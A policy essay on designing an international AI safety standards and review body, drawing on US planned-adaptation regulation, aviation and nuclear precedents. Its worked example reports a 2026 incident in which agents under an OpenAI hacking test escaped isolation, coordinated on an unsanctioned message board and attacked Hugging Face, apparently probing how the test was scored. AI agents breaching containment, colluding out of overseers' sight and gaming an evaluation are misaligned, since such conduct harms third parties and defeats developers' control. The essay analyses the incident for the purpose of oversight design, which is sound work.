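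Inspection in port works because ships have to go there and carry their certificates. A company can offer an AI model to users in another country without sending anything through customs, so there is no equivalent point at which to inspect it. ICAO's audits of states' safety oversight, which began in 1999, are a closer parallel. They give ICAO a way to find differences from its standards that states have not reported.

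An AI body could ask each member to report, within 60 days of every change, whether it has adopted the new text, plans to adopt it by a stated date, or will keep a different rule. The change would take effect even if members did not reply, whereas silence delayed changes under the 1960 version of SOLAS. The body would publish the names of members that had not replied, and its review teams could start with those countries.

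## Proposed designs for an AI standards and review body

No government has yet tried an international body that sets AI safety standards and reviews whether countries meet them. The evidence for any design therefore comes from argument and comparison with other fields, which is weaker than the record of a working body. One of the more useful comparisons is with American regulation, where a few programmes have kept their rules up to date for decades.

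### Rules that schedule their own review

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) asked how often US agencies revise old rules when knowledge improves. They call a programme "planned adaptation" if the agency, or the legislature behind it, has committed in advance to re-examine a rule from scratch, and someone makes a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review.

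McCray and colleagues collected 32 reported initiatives, and only five qualified. They dropped more than half because they could not confirm that an agency had carried out the initiative and changed substantive rules. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some other agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence, or gathered evidence but changed no rules. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used them to adjust a rule.

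The most developed of the five programmes covers air pollution. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six pollutants every five years. EPA staff summarise the research, outside scientists check the summary, and officials then decide whether to recommend a change. The EPA has often missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to. Even so, it has completed reviews for all six, tightening some standards and relaxing others.

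Congress also paid for ten years of research on airborne particles, timed to inform the coming reviews. As studies linked smaller particles more strongly to disease, the EPA stopped regulating all suspended particles together and set limits for those under 10 micrometres, and later for those under 2.5. The reviews changed both what the agency measured and how much it allowed. An AI body would likewise need to change what it measures whenever a test stopped distinguishing safer models from less safe ones.

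In aviation, one agency licenses aircraft and another, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after a controversy over DC-10 cargo doors that had failed in flight. The board leaves rulemaking to others, but the responsible authorities have carried out over 80 per cent of its more than 10,000 recommendations. McCray and colleagues found a similar separation in all five programmes between the people who assess the evidence and those who decide what the rule should be. This protects the assessment from political pressure and from a committee's reluctance to find fault with its own text.

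Planned adaptation also needs secure funding. A panel of scientists used to update America's recommended nutrient intakes about every five years. After its core funding ended in 1995, it could update them only when enough sponsors agreed to fund a particular review.

McCray and colleagues note that no agency had enthusiastically promoted planned adaptation for itself. Officials worry that a rule they may soon change is harder to enforce, that changing their minds looks weak, and that they lack the resources to re-examine old rules. Companies may also prefer a poor rule to one that keeps changing. In the most prominent cases, the pressure to adopt planned adaptation came from outside the agency. The founders of an AI body should therefore write the review dates and the research budget into the founding agreement.

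The survey was preliminary, covered one country, and did not measure whether planned adaptation made people safer. Later work extended the idea to fields that change faster than air pollution. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) describes a conference that discussed using planned adaptation for self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

### What the proposals offer on updating

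In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and the UN Secretary-General soon supported the idea, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Lawfare lists IAEA functions that an AI body might copy, including setting safety standards, monitoring compliance and carrying out inspections, but a body could do all of these without keeping its standards up to date.

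*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country's regulation met agreed minimum standards. Other countries would ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The proposal is modelled on ICAO, the IMO and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. National regulators would deal with the developers, which should allow quick responses to violations and keep company secrets within the country.

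Trager and colleagues claim that this arrangement would allow "agile standard setting" because the organisation would set only minimum standards. Their executive summary gives no procedure or timetable for revising those standards. It leaves the process for creating standards to governments, which would agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit. A short list of minimum standards is easier to revise than a large rulebook, but if the right to export depends on certification, a government that expects to fail a revised standard has a strong reason to block it.

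Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warn in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that international standard setting tends to be slow, while progress in frontier AI is rapid and unpredictable. They suggest that a governance body work with faster-moving expert organisations and use expedited procedures, which they don't specify. Small groups of countries could deal with urgent risks first, but countries left out at the start might then be harder to recruit. Ho and colleagues also point out that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available, so a body would have to keep revising its definition of "frontier" as well as its tests.

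National AI safety institutes could be the faster-moving experts. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that they have technical knowledge, international contacts and the ability to bring people together, and that they are part of government. Being part of government makes it easier for states to give them authority over a technical annex, though a change of government could change an institute's priorities.

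Other writers doubt that the IAEA is the right model. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) suggests expanding an agency such as the International Telecommunication Union, whose members revise its radio regulations at a world conference every three or four years. The conference is a good precedent for a fixed schedule, but it meets far too rarely to keep AI tests current. The Carnegie Endowment expects several overlapping institutions instead of one. A quick institution would then not have to wait for a slow one, but no institution would be obliged to act on another's findings.

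Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want every AI system to carry a machine-readable label covering topics such as bias, energy use and data sources. They would publish major versions of the label's format every few years, because updating too often causes "compliance fatigue", but allow faster extensions for particular fields. This schedule suits a reporting format because a form for stating energy use still works when models become more capable, whereas a test of hacking ability may not.

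In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, called for a system centred on the United Nations, with widely accepted standards as early as possible. Its *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommended setting capability thresholds before deployment and reassessing risks regularly. The summary gives no interval for reassessment, but it calls for prompt containment of frequent harms that spread quickly and long monitoring of slow social effects. The type of hazard is a better basis for a timetable than novelty and complexity, which the IAEA's long-term plan would use.

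### A layered design

The design below combines several of these ideas with the intervals that earlier evidence on tests and thresholds suggests. It is an untested illustration, and other combinations might work as well.

| Layer | Content | Who decides | Scheduled review | Quickest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Broad duties, such as keeping a model under control whenever it runs | All member states, by consensus | Every five years | About two years |
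| Requirements | What governments and developers must do | Member states, by a two-thirds vote | Every two years | Nine months: three before the vote and six after it |
| Annex | Tests, capability thresholds and the safeguards attached to them | A technical committee, mostly from national AI safety institutes | Tests every three months, the rest every six | A week to suspend a test; about two months to replace it |
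| Bulletins | New evidence and warnings | A permanent evidence office with no vote on the rules | Whenever evidence warrants it | One or two days |

The evidence office copies the separation between investigation and rulemaking that McCray and colleagues found. It investigates incidents, pays for research and publishes bulletins, but only the committee can change a test. The committee must answer each bulletin in writing within 60 days, and if it decides not to change the annex, it must explain why. Without that duty, the office's work could go unused, as the highway agency's studies did.

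Bulletins expire after six months unless the evidence office renews them. Without this limit, developers would soon have to read dozens of warnings to find out which still applied. If the committee misses a review date, any member state can put the overdue item to a vote. The vote takes the place of the lawsuits that pushed the EPA to act, because outsiders can seldom sue an international body.

Changes to the requirements would take effect by tacit acceptance, so a state that did nothing would not delay them. The committee could change how developers measure compliance, but only the member states could add a duty or lower a threshold enough to cover new companies. Weakening a safeguard would require a larger majority than strengthening one.

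### The Hugging Face break-in as a worked example

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a specific case for the design to address. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked its systems between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it was testing for hacking ability, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 26 August OpenAI published that report, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own.

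Suppose the layered body had already existed, the United States had been a member, and developers had been required to report a serious incident within 72 hours of discovery. OpenAI would have reported by 23 July, and the evidence office could have published a bulletin on 24 July warning developers that agents in a hacking test had left the test environment and telling them to check that similar tests were isolated. The office would have needed only an outline from OpenAI covering the kind of test, the models involved, how the agents seemed to have reached the internet, and whether the test had stopped. Some of the outline might have been wrong, so the office would have had to mark what it had not confirmed.

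By 31 July the technical committee could have suspended any test in the annex that relied on its environment to contain a highly capable agent attempting real attacks. The committee would have needed the test's network settings, the permissions OpenAI had given the agents, and a list of other tests with the same set-up. While a test is suspended, nobody can use it to measure a new model's hacking ability. On its own, the suspension would therefore have made it easier to release a dangerous model, so the committee should also have added a temporary rule that developers treat an untested model as if it had crossed the threshold.

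Writing a replacement in July would have been a mistake. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. A committee working from the first outline would probably have focused on the internet connection and overlooked the connections between agents. METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, so a good replacement would have had to change the scoring as well as the containment.

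This stage would have needed much more information from OpenAI, including the agents' messages, their recorded reasoning and a record of who noticed what and when. Hugging Face's records could have confirmed what the agents did inside its systems, but only OpenAI's could show how they had organised themselves. If the committee had received the reports on 26 August, it could have adopted a new procedure by 16 September, about eight weeks after OpenAI's discovery. The procedure might have required separation between agents, live monitoring and a named person with the power to stop the test. The committee could have waived the usual notice period because these were urgent new safeguards.

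The requirements would have changed later, if at all. If they had required developers to assess a model's risks before release but not before a dangerous test, member states could have received a proposal to close that gap in October 2026 and voted on it in January 2027. The change would have taken effect in July 2027. One company's incident is weak evidence for a rule that binds everyone, so the evidence office would have used those months to collect reports of near misses from other developers. Few such reports reach outsiders. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked better sharing of incidents and threat information second in importance among measures to improve AI security.

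The principles would have needed no change, because a duty to keep a model under control whenever it runs already covers a test.

On this timetable, the slowest change takes effect a year after the break-in, while it took five years to revise the nuclear standards to reflect the lessons of Fukushima. The comparison is unfair because the example assumes that the committee meets its deadlines, and the IAEA missed its own. The example also assumes that a company would quickly hand over embarrassing records and that its government would insist on it.

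### Reviewing against a dated version

If the annex can change every three months, a review team needs a fixed text to work from. The procedure could be:

1. When a country accepts a review, it and the team record the dated versions of the requirements and the annex that the team will use.
2. The team grades the country only against those versions.
3. In a separate part of its report, without grades, the team lists where the country falls short of later versions and bulletins. The country replies with a date for closing each gap.
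4. The evidence office records every finding under the number of the paragraph concerned, so that it can compare findings across countries.

For example, a review in October 2026 might use the versions of 1 July. If a national regulator had checked a developer's test environment only on paper, which the July text allows, the team would pass the regulator on that point but report separately that it fell short of the bulletin of 24 July. If the committee had suspended a test since July, the team would mark it "not assessed", because a pass on a test that no longer works would mislead people.

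The follow-up visit should come sooner than the IAEA's 18 months, because an annex updated quarterly could change six times in that period. Six months would give a regulator time to act while the version used in the original review is still reasonably relevant. The next full review would use the version current at that time. The body should also refuse to start a review using a version more than a year old, because otherwise a country could avoid a stricter text by postponing its review.

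A dated version of the standards matters even more if a review leads to a certificate, as in the plan by Trager and colleagues. A certificate with no end date would soon show compliance only with an obsolete text, but one that lapsed with every new version would disrupt trade every few months. A one-year certificate that states which version it covers is a reasonable compromise. Wasi and colleagues also propose revoking certification when monitoring shows that a system in use no longer matches its certified results, and the same rule could apply to a country whose regulator had stopped doing its job.

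Some models remain in use whatever the new version requires. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, explain that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can copy them, and the copies cannot be recalled. Users can also remove the built-in safeguards. A stricter annex can still bind companies that host such a model, but it comes too late to control private copies. Reviewers should therefore look first at how a regulator handles the decision to publish weights.

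Recurring findings can show which parts of the standard need work. If three of the last ten countries reviewed misread the same paragraph, the wording is probably at fault, and the committee should have to reconsider it. If all ten pass easily, the requirement may be too weak. The accident investigators that McCray and colleagues describe similarly use their database to find patterns that no single crash would reveal. Countries will be more willing to share findings if the office removes their names, although anonymity is hard to preserve when only a few countries have frontier developers.

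### The case for leaving tests out

Some of these arrangements would be unnecessary if the standard set duties and procedures instead of tests or thresholds. For example, it could require every developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer would choose the tests, and a regulator would decide whether the argument was convincing.

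Several publications support parts of this approach. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) recommend that certificates emphasise "governance criteria of enduring value", with technical criteria that change as the technology does. Wasi and colleagues prefer standards that state what a developer must demonstrate but not how. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by its capabilities rather than by a fixed amount of training compute, so its definition can still apply if developers change how they build models.

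Besides lasting longer, a procedural standard would be easier for countries to agree on and would reduce the temptation to train a model to pass a known test. In the Hugging Face case, a safety case would have had to explain, before the test began, why the agents could not get out. A good reviewer might then have asked whether the agents could communicate with one another.

But a reviewer might also have accepted the argument, since OpenAI itself apparently expected the isolation to work. Safety cases depend heavily on the skill of the people who check them. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. A regulator without strong technical staff can check whether a developer ran a required test, but it will find it much harder to spot the weak step in a 200-page argument written by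 the developer's experts.

Duties can also last because they require little. Cihon and colleagues, for example, mention ethics training for AI developers as an enduring criterion. It will be as easy to check in 2036 as in 2026, but it reveals almost nothing about whether a particular model can break into a company's computer systems. Similarly, a duty to keep the air healthy would never have needed revision, but cities could not have used it to tell whether their air was clean enough. The EPA's numerical limit gave them a standard to meet, and its reviews corrected that limit.

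Wasi and colleagues suggest a compromise called "comply or explain", in which a company may depart from a standard if it publicly explains why. They recommend it for lower-risk or rapidly changing fields and suggest compulsory standards for high-risk systems. Frontier AI is both high-risk and rapidly changing, so their advice supports both approaches. It is probably better to require a safety case alongside a small set of compulsory tests. A developer with a better test could use it in the safety case, but would also run the compulsory one until the committee agreed to replace it. Running one more test usually costs little compared with training a frontier model, and the results would let regulators compare developers.

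### The burden on small states

A standard with four layers and a quarterly annex is a lot for a small government to follow. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) suggests that the upper layers would be easier to follow. Almost all of the twenty jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms, drawing on the same few international texts, but they differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen define general-purpose AI in their rules, but only the European Union and South Korea add a numerical trigger. The other fifteen define it by a written description or by the kind of content a model produces, so a new compute threshold in the annex would have no obvious place in their rules.

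Countries without a frontier developer don't need most of the annex, but they do need to receive bulletins, report incidents and know which foreign products come from a well-regulated country. The organisation Trager and colleagues propose would monitor companies on behalf of any state that asked, which would spare small states the cost of their own testing laboratories. Even these lighter duties would take work. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 per cent of the countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

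Lighter duties could also leave small states with little influence. They would vote on the principles and requirements, but experts from a few rich countries would write the tests that models must pass before reaching everyone else. Trager and colleagues want both frontier and non-frontier states on their organisation's board. An AI body could also reserve seats for both groups on its technical committee, and pay for experts to represent governments that have nobody to send.

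### Dependence on developers' data

Every layer of the design relies on information that developers hold. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that outsiders could not verify whether companies followed their own safety frameworks or whether the frameworks worked. Wasi and colleagues distinguish between the integrity of a reported result and its truthfulness. A digital signature can prove that nobody has altered a test score since the developer signed it, but not that the developer ran a fair test. To check that, an independent tester has to repeat the test on the same data.

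Independent testing requires access to the model, and governments will worry about who gets it. Trager and colleagues warn that a state might use a monitoring body to obtain a competitor's technology, which is one reason they leave contact with companies to national regulators. Other countries must then trust the regulator of the country that gains most from the company's success. A small international team could reduce the problem by examining records and running tests on the developer's premises, without taking copies away.

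Finding independent testers is also difficult. Gekker and colleagues, who recommend protocols for auditing AI companies, disclose that three of them work for Irregular, which sells such assessments to frontier developers and governments. RAND had independent reviewers read the disclosure before they judged the paper, a sensible safeguard where such overlap is hard to avoid.

Developers could pay for the evidence without controlling it. McCray and colleagues describe a 2006 plan for American drug safety in which regulators would review each new drug after five years on the market. A public–private partnership would raise money for the necessary studies, partly from manufacturers. An AI body could charge frontier developers a fee and let its evidence office choose the testers. It should also require developers to keep full records of dangerous tests for at least two years, because the office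 may not know which records matter until long after the test.
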